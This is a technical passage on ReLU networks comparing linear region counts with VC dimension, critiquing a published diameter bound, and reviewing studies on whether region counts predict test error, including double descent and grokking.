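A class with infinitely many members, each with about a million pieces, can have a low VC dimension. Let s be the sawtooth and t a number between 0 and 1, and give x the label 1 when s(x) exceeds t and 0 otherwise. Raising t can only turn labels from 1 to 0, so if some t labels one point 1 and another 0, no other t gives them the opposite labels. The class therefore cannot shatter two points, and its VC dimension is 1.

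In the sawtooth network, t corresponds to the output bias. If all three parameters of the output layer vary and the 118 parameters of the hidden layers stay fixed, the output is a weighted sum of three fixed functions: the outputs of the last two hidden units and the constant 1. These sums form a three-dimensional vector space. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, cite a theorem that the signs of the functions in a vector space have a VC dimension equal to the dimension of the space, so this class has VC dimension 3.

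### Functions on the line with K free pieces

The maximum region count and the VC dimension differ by only one for the class of continuous functions of one input with at most K linear pieces, where the breakpoints and slopes can be chosen freely. The VC dimension of this class is K + 1.

To shatter K + 1 points, assign the value 1 to each point with label 1 and −1 to each point with label 0. Join neighbouring points by straight lines and extend the outermost lines to infinity. The resulting function has at most K pieces, and its sign gives the required labels.

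For the upper bound, suppose that a function f in the class gives alternating labels to K + 2 points. If f is zero at any of these points, lower it slightly so that it is negative there, which changes neither the labels nor the number of pieces. Now f has opposite signs at neighbouring points, so it has a zero in each of the K + 1 gaps. There are only K pieces, so two of these zeros lie on the same piece. A straight line with two zeros is zero everywhere between them, so f is zero at one of the K + 2 points, which contradicts its being positive or negative at each of them. The class therefore cannot shatter K + 2 points.

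Three pieces, for example, are enough to label any four points in all 16 ways, but labelling five points 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 requires four pieces. Cubic polynomials also have VC dimension 4 on the line, since they have four coefficients.

The construction works for every set of K + 1 points. Blais and colleagues define the "lower VC dimension" of a class as the largest k for which the class shatters every set of k points. For free pieces, the lower VC dimension equals the VC dimension. For deep ReLU networks, it can be much smaller than the VC dimension, since Sontag's theorem limits it to the order of W.

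In a network with one input and one hidden layer, the linear pieces can be set almost independently. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues, 2019) points out that, on the interval from 0 to 1, n units can compute every continuous piecewise linear function with up to n pieces, and no function with more than n + 1. The VC dimension is therefore n + 1 or n + 2. The network has 3n + 1 parameters, so its maximal region count, VC dimension and number of parameters all grow linearly with n.

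Deep, narrow networks can also produce a number of freely chosen pieces proportional to their number of parameters. Daubechies and colleagues prove this for any fixed width of at least four. By their formulas, a network with 500 hidden layers of four units each, which has 9,993 parameters, can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function on the interval from 0 to 1 with up to 1,000 breakpoints inside it. The network architecture therefore shatters every set of 1,002 points in the interval. It can also produce functions with at least 4⁵⁰⁰ pieces, but these have what they call "a very special structure".

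The upper bound of K + 1 holds for any class of one-input functions with at most K pieces each, even if the pieces are not free. The VC dimension of a one-input network is therefore at most its maximal region count plus one. The lower bound requires free pieces, and deep networks have far too few parameters to set each piece freely.

### Pieces that share parameters

A network with one input and 20 hidden layers of two units can compute the sawtooth with 2²⁰ pieces. If it could choose those pieces freely, its VC dimension would be at least 1,048,577. But the network has only 121 parameters, and the explicit upper bound by Bartlett and colleagues gives a much lower limit. In the notation of that bound, L = 21, S = 1,341 and R = 441, so the VC dimension is at most

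21 + 1,341 × log₂(4e × 441 × log₂(2e × 441)) ≈ 21,100,

about one fiftieth of the value for free pieces. The difference grows quickly with depth:

| Hidden layers of two units | Parameters | Pieces of the sawtooth | Upper bound on VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 1,024 | About 5,100 |
| 14 | 85 | 16,384 | About 10,100 |
| 20 | 121 | 1,048,576 | About 21,100 |
| 40 | 241 | About 1.1 trillion | About 90,900 |

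Doubling the depth from 20 to 40 squares the number of pieces but multiplies the bound on VC dimension by only about four. With 13 or fewer hidden layers, the bound exceeds the number of pieces, so it does not prove that the two measures differ.

Region count and VC dimension differ because the linear pieces share parameters. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases. The network's four activation patterns give four linear maps, each a 2 × 2 matrix, so there are 16 entries. If both units are off, the matrix is zero. If only one unit is on, the matrix is a column of output weights times a row of input weights, so its determinant is zero and it has three free numbers. If both are on, the matrix is the sum of the two single-unit matrices, so six free numbers determine all 16 entries.

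The network has eight parameters but only six free numbers. Each hidden unit accounts for one of the two extra parameters, because doubling its input weights and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, study the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter a network's outputs. Like the region count, it is defined for one setting of the weights. For the network with 20 hidden layers, it is at most 121 − 40 = 81, even at weights that produce a million pieces.

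Grigsby and Lindsey also define a local version of the VC dimension, the persistent pseudodimension, which covers only functions the network can reach by small changes to its weights. They prove that for almost all weights it is at least the functional dimension, and they conjecture that the two are equal. If they are, the persistent pseudodimension is at most 81 for almost all weights of this architecture. The VC dimension of the whole class can be larger, because different labellings may come from weights that are far apart.

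### One region and a large VC dimension

An affine function has one linear region, but the class of affine functions of n0 inputs has VC dimension n0 + 1. For images with 784 pixels, that VC dimension is 785, while the class of million-piece networks with frozen hidden layers has VC dimension 3.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves the result with linear algebra. Given n0 + 2 points, append a 1 to each, which produces n0 + 2 vectors with n0 + 1 entries. These vectors are linearly dependent, so there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of cᵢ times the i-th vector is zero. It follows that every affine function f satisfies

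c₁f(x₁) + c₂f(x₂) + … = 0.

At least one cᵢ is positive, after reversing all their signs if necessary. Suppose an affine function f gives label 1 to exactly the points where cᵢ is positive. Then f is positive at those points and zero or negative at the others. This makes the sum positive, which is impossible, so no affine function produces this labelling. Conversely, an affine function can take any n0 + 1 values at the origin and the n0 points one unit along each axis, so the class shatters those points.

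With several inputs, the limit of K + 1 therefore fails for K = 1, and it also fails for larger K. The minimum of K affine functions of two inputs has at most K linear regions, and it is positive inside a convex polygon with at most K sides, which may extend to infinity. For K ≥ 2, such polygons shatter 2K + 1 points on a circle. In any labelling, at most K of the points have label 0 or at most K have label 1. In the first case, a separate side of the polygon can cut off each point labelled 0. In the second, a polygon drawn tightly around the points labelled 1 excludes the rest. Functions with at most three regions can therefore shatter seven points in the plane, compared with four on the line.

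In higher dimensions, Blais and colleagues report that the VC dimension of intersections of K half-spaces is of order n0 × K × log K. The factor n0 comes from the freedom to tilt each boundary, not from the number of regions.

### Cells in input space and parameter space

Proofs of upper bounds on region counts and on VC dimension both work layer by layer, limiting how often each layer can divide the existing cells. For region counts, the parameters are fixed and the cells lie in input space, while for VC dimension, the inputs are fixed and the cells lie in parameter space.

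Alexandr and Montúfar define both subdivisions. Researchers have used the cells in input space to study expressivity and the cells in parameter space to study complexity measures in statistical learning theory.

| | Region count | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The parameters | m inputs |
| Space divided into cells | Input space, with n0 dimensions | Parameter space, with W dimensions |
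| Boundaries within an existing cell | Flat | Possibly curved |
| Limit on the pieces of each cell | Zaslavsky's formula | Warren's lemma |
| Use of the final count | Limits the regions of one network | Limits the labellings of m inputs, and so the m for which all 2ᵐ can occur |

The counts in input space and parameter space both have the dimension of the space in the exponent, and parameter space usually has many more dimensions, so its count is usually much larger. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of four units has at most 121 linear regions, but can produce at most 2⁸⁹² labellings of 2,000 inputs. A bound on one count does not give a bound on the other, because the cells are in different spaces.

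Hanin and Rolnick blur this distinction when they write that worst-case bounds on the number of regions "are used to control the VC-dimension of ReLU networks". They cite the paper by Bartlett and colleagues, its conference version, and a 1998 paper by Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir. But Bartlett and colleagues get their upper bound by counting cells in parameter space, and they describe their proof as very similar to the one from 1998. The remark is reasonable if it refers to a shared method of proof, but misleading if it means that a limit on linear regions implies a limit on VC dimension, which is true for networks with one input but not in general.

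Bartlett and colleagues count pieces in input space to find out how far their lower bound can be raised.

### Why bit extraction needs many pieces

Bit extraction stores each row of labels in the binary digits of one weight. To look up the last label in a row of m, the network has to find the last digit of an m-digit binary number. After rescaling, this means computing x mod 2 (0 for even x, 1 for odd x) for every whole number x from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1.

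The sawtooth made by applying the tent function m times maps x/2ᵐ to 0 if x is even and to 1 if x is odd. For m = 2, the inputs 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ give 0, 1, 0 and 1. A network with 20 hidden layers of two units each can therefore find the last digit of any 20-digit binary number.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that no network can do much better for its size. If a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers, including the output layer, computes x mod 2 with an error below ½ at each of these whole numbers, then m is at most of order L × log(W/L).

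For ReLU networks, the product bound on the number of pieces along a line gives a short proof:

1. As x goes from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1, the output must alternate between values below ½ and values above ½, so it crosses ½ at least 2ᵐ − 1 times.
2. Two of these crossings cannot lie on the same linear piece, for the same reason as in the proof for K free pieces. The network therefore has at least 2ᵐ − 1 pieces.
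3. The number of pieces is at most the product of (nᵢ + 1) over the hidden layers, where nᵢ is the number of units in layer i. The network has no more units than parameters, so this product is at most (1 + W/L)^L.
4. It follows that 2ᵐ − 1 ≤ (1 + W/L)^L, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

With 20 hidden layers of two units, the network has at most 3²⁰ pieces, or about 3.5 billion, so m cannot exceed 31. The tent construction reaches m = 20. The original proof counts paths from the input to the output rather than pieces, so it also covers activation functions with curved pieces. For ReLU it gives a limit of L × log₂(26W/L), which is 151 digits for this network.

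A table for bit extraction has at most W rows, since each row needs its own weight, and the theorem limits the number of columns to the order of L × log(W/L). Bit extraction therefore cannot improve the existing lower bound by more than a constant factor.

The theorem also explains how the region count can grow exponentially with depth while the VC dimension grows only linearly, for a given number of parameters. Reading a row of m labels takes about 2ᵐ pieces, but the row adds only m points to the shattered set. Adding one more label to every row doubles the number of pieces needed. The VC dimension therefore depends on the logarithm of the region count, and W times the logarithm of (1 + W/L)^L has the same order as the lower bound. This comparison concerns the largest values over all architectures with W parameters and L layers, so it does not give the VC dimension of a particular architecture,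 let alone that of a class whose hidden layers are frozen.

### A mistaken bound from the ReLU transition graph

Dhayalkar (2025), in *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph*, claims as a theorem that the VC dimension of the class is at most the diameter of a network's transition graph. This graph has one node for each activation region and an edge between any two regions that share a wall. Its diameter is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two regions that are farthest apart.

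A single ReLU unit is a counterexample. With two inputs, it divides the plane into two regions, so the graph has two nodes, one edge and diameter 1. The unit's output is positive on one side of a line, and the weights can place that line anywhere. The unit therefore shatters the three corners of a triangle. With n0 inputs it shatters n0 + 1 points, while the diameter remains 1.

The proof's mistake is the claim that "To shatter N points, there must exist at least 2^N distinct activation patterns". Shattering requires 2ᴺ different labellings, but each labelling may use different weights. For fixed weights, N points lie in at most N activation regions. The single unit has only two activation patterns, on and off, but changing its weights moves its boundary, which is enough to produce all eight labellings of the triangle's corners.

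It is also unclear which graph the theorem refers to, because each setting of the weights has its own. If all the weights are zero, there is only one region and the diameter is 0. The theorem is still false if we choose the weights that give the largest diameter, since the single unit never has a diameter above 1.

Wider networks violate the bound too. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of k ≥ 2 units. Each unit outputs how far a point lies beyond one side of a convex polygon, and the network outputs a small positive constant minus the sum of these distances. If the constant is small enough, the network's output is positive at the chosen points inside the polygon and negative at those outside. By the polygon argument above, the network therefore shatters 2k + 1 points on a circle. But a typical straight line between two regions crosses each of the k boundaries at most once,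 so the diameter is at most k.

A later step of the proof fails independently. In a network with U units, at most C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, D) patterns differ from a given one in D units or fewer. Dhayalkar states, citing Sauer's lemma, that this sum is less than 2ᴺ unless D is at least N, the number of points. But with U = 100, D = 2 and N = 12, the sum is 5,051 and 2ᴺ is 4,096. The inequality would be correct if U were equal to N.

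Dhayalkar's experiments could not reveal the problem. They used networks with two inputs, two to four hidden layers and 4 to 128 units per layer. Dhayalkar replaced the VC dimension with the number of distinct activation patterns of one network at ten random inputs. This number cannot exceed ten, so any graph with a diameter of ten or more passes the test automatically. It also does not measure how many labellings the class can produce, because the weights stay the same for all ten inputs.

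The same paper's upper bound on the number of regions is also wrong. Its proof replaces the L-th power of a sum by the sum of the L-th powers, which is smaller. For two inputs and three hidden layers of six units, the formula allows at most 3,592 regions, but the construction by Serra and colleagues produces at least 5,632.

A corrected version of the diameter bound holds for networks with one input. Their activation regions are consecutive intervals, so the diameter is the number of regions minus one. Let D be the largest diameter over all choices of weights. Then no function in the class has more than D + 1 pieces, and by the argument for K pieces the VC dimension is at most D + 2. With two or more inputs, no bound that depends only on the diameter can hold for all networks, because a single unit has VC dimension n0 + 1, which grows with the number of inputs n0, while its diameter stays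 at 1.

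## Region counts and VC dimension as predictors of test error

If a class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, then with enough training examples, the test error of every member is probably close to its training error. The theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971 makes this precise. It assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from the same distribution, and test error here means the probability of mislabelling a new example. For m training examples and a class with growth function Π, the probability that any classifier in the class has training and test errors more than ε apart is at most

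4 × Π(2m) × e^(−mε²/8).

The exponential factor comes from a single classifier, whose training error is an average over m independent examples and so is rarely far from its test error. To cover a class that may have infinitely many members, the proof compares the training sample with a second sample of m examples. The class can produce at most Π(2m) different labellings of these 2m examples, so the proof only has to add up a finite number of failure probabilities. If the VC dimension is v, Π(2m) grows at most like m to the power v, so the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than Π(2m) grows. The theorem's bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly like √(v/m).

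### The bound for a small digit classifier

Consider a network that separates even digits from odd ones in MNIST images, with 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. It has 25,153 parameters. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025), in *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, derive from the proof by Bartlett and colleagues that the growth function of a ReLU network is at most (4eLm)^(LW), where L includes the output layer. Here L is 2, so the exponent LW is 50,306. MNIST has 60,000 training images. For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem gives

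ε² = (8/60,000) × (50,306 × ln(8e × 2 × 60,000) + ln 80) ≈ 99,

so ε is about 10. Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take about a billion images.

Kůrková and Sanguineti use an inequality with smaller constants, which would give 4.9. However, their proof counts only the labellings of the training examples. Two classifiers that agree on every training example can still differ on new ones, which is why the classical proof needs a second sample.

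The bound is weak even for much simpler classifiers. A linear classifier on 784 pixels has VC dimension 785, for which the theorem bounds the gap by 0.79, more than the 0.5 error of random guessing. With 60,000 examples, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the VC dimension is 6 or less.

### Random labels

Experiments with random labels show that many networks have a large capacity, so for these networks a value of 10 is not just the result of a loose proof. The best-known result, by Zhang and colleagues (2017), is that networks easily fit random labels with ordinary training. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) cite this result in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, and they also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels until the networks reproduced every training label.

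If all CIFAR-10 labels are random, a network that fits the training set perfectly still mislabels about 90% of new images, because there are ten classes. A generalisation bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and that holds for every distribution, has to cover this case. For an architecture that reliably fits random labels, the bound must therefore be at least 0.9. With two classes, Sauer's lemma also implies that an architecture that can produce more than half of all labellings of m images has a VC dimension of at least m/2.

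A class with a small growth function cannot fit random labels. Kůrková and Sanguineti prove an inequality that gives a lower bound on its error. For coin-toss labels on 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the inequality implies that even the best linear classifier almost certainly gets at least 31% of the labels wrong.

Architectures that can fit random labels often have low test error when trained on real ones, so the architecture alone cannot explain the low error. The explanation has to involve the data, the training method or the function the network learned. Unlike VC dimension, the region count is a property of the learned function, so it might help explain the low test error.

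### Bounds from a small region count

Trained networks usually have far fewer linear regions than their architecture allows. However, the theorem requires a function class chosen before seeing the data, so it does not apply to the smaller class of functions with at most K linear regions if K is chosen from the trained network's region count.

One solution is to fix K in advance and reject any network that has more than K regions. Another is to use nested classes of functions with at most 2, 4, 8, … regions. If the bound for the first class is allowed to fail with probability δ/2, the second with probability δ/4 and so on, all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One can then use the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained network. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation uses nested classes to choose a classifier, by minimising the sum of the training error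 and a penalty for the size of the class.

For networks with one input, counting pieces can give a useful bound on the gap between training and test error. Functions with at most K pieces have VC dimension K + 1. A network with one input and three hidden layers of 32 units has about 97 pieces before training and can have up to 35,937. If it still has about 97 after training on 60,000 examples, it belongs to the class with at most 128 pieces, and the theorem with δ = 5% bounds the gap by 0.37. If we use only the architecture's maximum, the bound is more than 3. Choosing K after training barely loosens the bound, because splitting δ across the possible values of K adds only a logarithmic term.

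The approach fails for images. A one-layer network with 784 inputs and 96 units typically has 2⁹⁶ regions, so the count is large. Even functions with few regions form a large class when there are many inputs. With K boundaries free to tilt, the VC dimension can grow like 784 × K × log K, which exceeds 60,000 at K = 100 even without the logarithm. Counting regions along lines does not help either, because affine functions have only one region on every line but still have VC dimension 785.

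The pieces of a deep network also share parameters. For a network that computes the sawtooth with 2²⁰ pieces, a penalty based on the region count would be about fifty times too large even if the architecture's VC dimension equalled its upper bound.

### A bound without the architecture

Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a bound on test error that contains neither the VC dimension nor the number of parameters. It holds under restrictive conditions:

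- There are no more training examples than input dimensions, so at most 784 for MNIST.
- The training inputs are linearly independent.
- No layer is wider than the one before it.
- The network has specific weights that Bapu and colleagues construct without gradient descent.

The weights of the constructed network's first layer solve a system of linear equations, so that the layer maps each training image to its label, a vector with a 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. The labels contain no negative numbers, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, the remaining layers copy them to the output, and the training error is zero. The network is a linear regression with negative outputs replaced by zero, and it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear regions. Its test error cannot depend on the depth, because the later layers only copy the first layer's output.

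Bapu and colleagues measure test error by the squared distance between the output and the correct label. For a test image x′ with label y′, this is at most

the smallest value of (|W₁(x′ − x)| + |y′ − y|)² over all training examples (x, y),

where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. The reason is that the network outputs exactly y at x, and its output changes by at most |W₁(x′ − x)| on the way to x′. The formula contains the test label y′. One therefore cannot evaluate the bound before seeing the test set, whereas a VC bound needs only the training error.

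In experiments with 20 to 200 training digits and 20 test images, the bound was on average 1.22 times the test error for the constructed networks. For networks trained by gradient descent from random weights, a version of the bound that includes the norm of the second layer's weights was on average 34.5 times the test error. The result shows that an overparametrised network can have a useful bound that doesn't depend on its size, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training finds networks that generalise.

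### More regions as a strength or a weakness

Even if region counts do not give useful bounds, they could correlate with test error. Serra and colleagues give reasons to expect a correlation in either direction. A network with very many regions might put every training point in its own region and memorise the labels, which would increase test error. But more regions allow a network to follow the true boundary between the classes more closely, which would reduce the error.

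Their exact counts for two-layer digit classifiers with 22 hidden units support the second view. They trained ten networks for each way of dividing the units between the layers. Among the networks with at least four units in each layer, those with more regions tended to have lower training and test errors. Networks with a very narrow layer could have many regions and still perform badly.

These networks all had the same total number of units but different numbers of parameters. A first layer of 4 units has 3,136 weights from the pixels, while one of 18 units has 14,112. A wide first layer also avoids the bottleneck that reduces the region count. The extra weights could therefore account for both the additional regions and the lower error. Comparing the ten networks within a single configuration would remove this difference.

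### Networks of different sizes

Novak and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison. They trained fully connected networks with many combinations of width, depth, activation function, initialisation and optimiser. They kept the 2,160 networks that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 2,097 that reached at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Because all these networks had practically zero training error, differences in their test error were differences in the generalisation gap.

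For each network, they measured two quantities near test images. The first was the number of times a hidden unit switches state, called transitions, along a closed path in input space. The path passes through horizontally shifted copies of an image, so it stays close to realistic inputs. They checked the activation pattern at evenly spaced points, and this sampling can miss very narrow regions.

The second quantity was the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels. This norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how much the probabilities change when the image changes slightly. It depends on how steep the function is, whereas the number of transitions depends on how often the slope changes.

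The Jacobian norm correlated with the generalisation gap on every dataset tested. The number of transitions did not generally correlate with the gap, because it depended strongly on the number of units. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the count along a line is roughly proportional to the number of units. Across networks of different sizes, the count therefore largely measures size, which predicted generalisation poorly. The network with the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data.

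The Jacobian norm also has a weakness, because it partly reflects how confident the network is. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the difference between the two scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a confident prediction has a small norm even where the scores change steeply. Novak and colleagues found that some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. The norm of the scores' derivatives leaves out this factor, but it predicted test performance less well.

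In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) trained versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network with skip connections, that differed only in width. They used CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels made noisy. Each version trained for 400 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, without data augmentation or explicit regularisation. The base width, which sets the number of channels in every layer, went up to the standard value of 64.

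| Base width | Training error | Test error | Region density | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Falls, but stays above 30% | Falls | Rises | Low |
| 4 to 16 | Falls to zero at 16 | Rises to its peak at 16 | Rises | Rises to its peak at 16 |
| 16 to 64 | Zero | Falls again | Rises | Falls |

The second fall in test error is known as double descent. The width at which the network first fits all the training labels, here 16, is the interpolation threshold. Region density rose throughout, while test error fell, rose and fell again. The rising count would have suggested overfitting between widths 4 and 16, and good generalisation at smaller or larger widths.

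### Absolute deviation

The last column of the table is a measure that Gamba and colleagues introduced to contrast with region density. For two inputs x₀ and x₁, they compare the network's output along the straight segment between them with the straight line that joins the outputs at its ends. The absolute deviation is the area between the two graphs:

‖x₁ − x₀‖ × ∫ |f(x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) − (1 − t)f(x₀) − tf(x₁)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

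It is zero exactly when the output is affine along the segment. For a classifier, they compute it for each class score and combine the results into one number.

The sawtooth with 2²⁰ pieces is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, so its deviation is the area under its graph, which is ½. Multiplying the function by 0.001 reduces the deviation to 0.0005 but leaves the number of pieces unchanged. A single tent of the same height as the original sawtooth also has deviation ½, even though it has only two pieces.

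Gamba and colleagues measured density and deviation on 1,024 closed paths. Each path connects a training image to shifted copies of itself, with eight points arranged around a circle. Their algorithm steps from one region boundary to the next, so it misses only extremely narrow regions. In the settings they tested, the rank correlation between density and deviation across paths in the same network was between −0.15 and 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

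Absolute deviation depends on the scale of a classifier's scores, so doubling them all doubles the deviation without changing any predicted label. Gamba and colleagues present the measure as a contrast to region density, not as a new predictor of generalisation. It agrees closely with test error in the double-descent experiment, but this is a correlation across one family of networks.

### The same architecture with different training

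Network size cannot confound a comparison between networks with the same architecture. Novak and colleagues trained pairs of such networks that differed in one setting. In some pairs, one network was trained on true labels and the other on random labels. In others, only one network used data augmentation (extra training images made by shifting the originals). Other pairs differed in activation function or in whether each training step used the whole dataset or a small batch.

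The Jacobian norm was generally lower in the setting with the smaller generalisation gap. The number of transitions usually showed the same pattern, except in the comparison of full-batch and small-batch training. The comparison of ReLU and HardSigmoid is hard to interpret because HardSigmoid has two breakpoints per unit, which alone can produce more transitions.

The pattern did not carry over to convolutional networks. Gamba and colleagues compared, path by path, networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels with networks that had completely fitted noisy ones. In ResNet18, between 78% and 100% of the paths crossed more regions with noisy labels than with clean ones, depending on the amount of noise. In VGG8, a convolutional network without skip connections, almost none of the paths did. One figure caption in the paper swaps the two architectures. Absolute deviation was higher with noisy labels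 on at least 99% of the paths in both architectures.

Data augmentation also had inconsistent effects on region density. In Novak and colleagues' fully connected networks, it reduced both the number of transitions and the generalisation gap. But in ResNet18, about 97% of the paths crossed at least as many regions with augmentation as without it. For VGG8 on CIFAR-10, the result varied greatly between training runs. A higher region count can therefore accompany better or worse training data, depending on the architecture.

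A network's training objective can also change the count. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, with seven objectives. One is standard classification, which trains the network to predict labels. Triplet loss and SupCon use labels to bring the features of images from the same class closer together. The other four are self-supervised, so they use no labels and instead train the encoder to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Two of these, SimCLR and MoCo, also push the features of different images apart.

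Muthivhi and van Zyl used SplineCam to count the encoder's regions on a plane through three images from different classes. These are the results after 100 epochs on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothing:

| Method | Uses labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
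| Triplet loss | Yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | Yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | No | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | No | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | No | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
| BYOL | No | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

They conclude that self-supervised methods need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. On MNIST, SimCLR has only a third as many regions as the classifier, but it also makes over a third more errors. A fairer comparison is with SupCon earlier in training, when it had 7,200 regions and nearly the same accuracy as SimCLR (83.7%). SimCLR still had about 40% fewer regions.

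In the table, methods with more regions tended to be more accurate on both datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, so the results do not support the idea that fewer regions lead to better accuracy. MoCo is an exception, with twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST but much lower accuracy. Seven methods are too few for a firm conclusion in either direction. On MNIST, the classifier and SimCLR used the same encoder, number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, but their objectives differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the region count from that of the objective. All the MNIST accuracies are well below the 95% to 98% that Hanin and Rolnick's networks reached.

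Region counts were more useful for detecting a failed training run. SimSiam needs a prediction head to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same features. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed the head, the number of regions fell to about 5% of its initial value within 150 training steps. The spread of the features, a standard indicator of collapse, did not begin its gradual decline until around step 400.

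### Training for more regions near the data

If having more regions improved accuracy, a training method that creates more regions should reduce test error. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, tested this by penalising the size of each unit's pre-activation, its input to ReLU. Making pre-activations small at the training points should bring the units' boundaries closer to those points and divide the space around them into more regions. The penalty is strongest in the early layers and fades to zero during training.

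They first tested the method on 500 random points in the plane, using two architectures, a plain network with five hidden layers of 32 units and one with skip connections. They trained each with and without the penalty and counted every region in a square. The penalty increased the number of regions in both architectures, and test accuracy was higher in most epochs. But if the labels were independent of the points' positions, no classifier could do better than chance on new points on average, so that accuracy would not measure generalisation. The results on two datasets with a learnable structure are more informative. The penalty again increased the number of regions, and accuracy was higher early in training.

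On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wei and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, each with and without the penalty but otherwise using the same training recipe. Accuracy rose faster at first with the penalty, but final accuracy was about the same either way, and slightly higher with the penalty in some cases. When the penalty stayed at full strength throughout training, final accuracy was lower. They did not count regions on ImageNet, because exact counting takes too much computation for networks of this size.

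These are the only experiments here that try to change the region count directly while keeping the architecture and the rest of the training the same, but they don't isolate its effect because the penalty also changes the scale of the numbers inside the network. Halving a unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights halves its pre-activation without moving its boundary or changing the function. The vision transformer also learned faster with the penalty, although its smooth activation functions give it no linear regions. At least part of the benefit may come from easier optimisation.

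Adding the sawtooth of height 0.001 in one pixel's value to one class's score would change the region count and almost nothing else. It can change a predicted label only where that class's score is within 0.001 of the highest score. If few images are that close to a decision boundary, test error barely changes.

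## Measures proposed in place of the raw count

The raw region count gives every boundary between linear regions the same weight, regardless of how far it lies from the data or how little the slope changes there. Absolute deviation avoids this by measuring how far a network's output departs from a straight line. Most other proposals still use counts, but they count near the data or only where the predicted label changes.

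### Boundaries near a data point

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count how many hidden units switch between on and off close to a data point, and call the result local complexity. Their method has three steps:

1. Pick P random directions at right angles to one another, and go a distance r from the data point both ways along each of them. This gives the 2P corners of a small neighbourhood.
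2. Pass the corners through the network.
3. In each layer, count the units whose input is positive at some corners and negative at others.

In most of their experiments P is 25 and r is 0.005, and they average over about 1,000 data points.

With two inputs, the neighbourhood is a diamond. If it is centred at the origin with r = 0.1, its corners are (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). The unit max(0, x + y − 0.05) receives 0.05 at two corners and −0.15 at the other two, so it adds one to the count. The unit max(0, x + y − 0.15) receives a negative value at all four, so it adds nothing.

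The test is exact for first-layer units, but it can miss boundaries in later layers. Suppose the first layer outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and a second-layer unit receives their sum minus r/2. The unit's input is positive at both corners, x = r and x = −r, so the test misses the unit even though it switches off and on again between them. Small neighbourhoods reduce such errors. In a convolutional network, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for r up to 0.014. In a network trained on MNIST, their count followed a similar trend to exact region counts from SplineCam.

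### Delayed generalisation and delayed robustness

Humayun and colleagues used local complexity to study grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Humayun and colleagues found a similar delay for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. Many networks began to classify these correctly only long after their accuracy on ordinary test images had levelled off.

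Local complexity around the data typically fell at first, then rose until the network fitted the training set, and finally fell again. In a fully connected network with four layers of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 training steps, at about the same time as the network started to resist adversarial examples. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 also started to resist them after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on adversarial examples as on ordinary ones.

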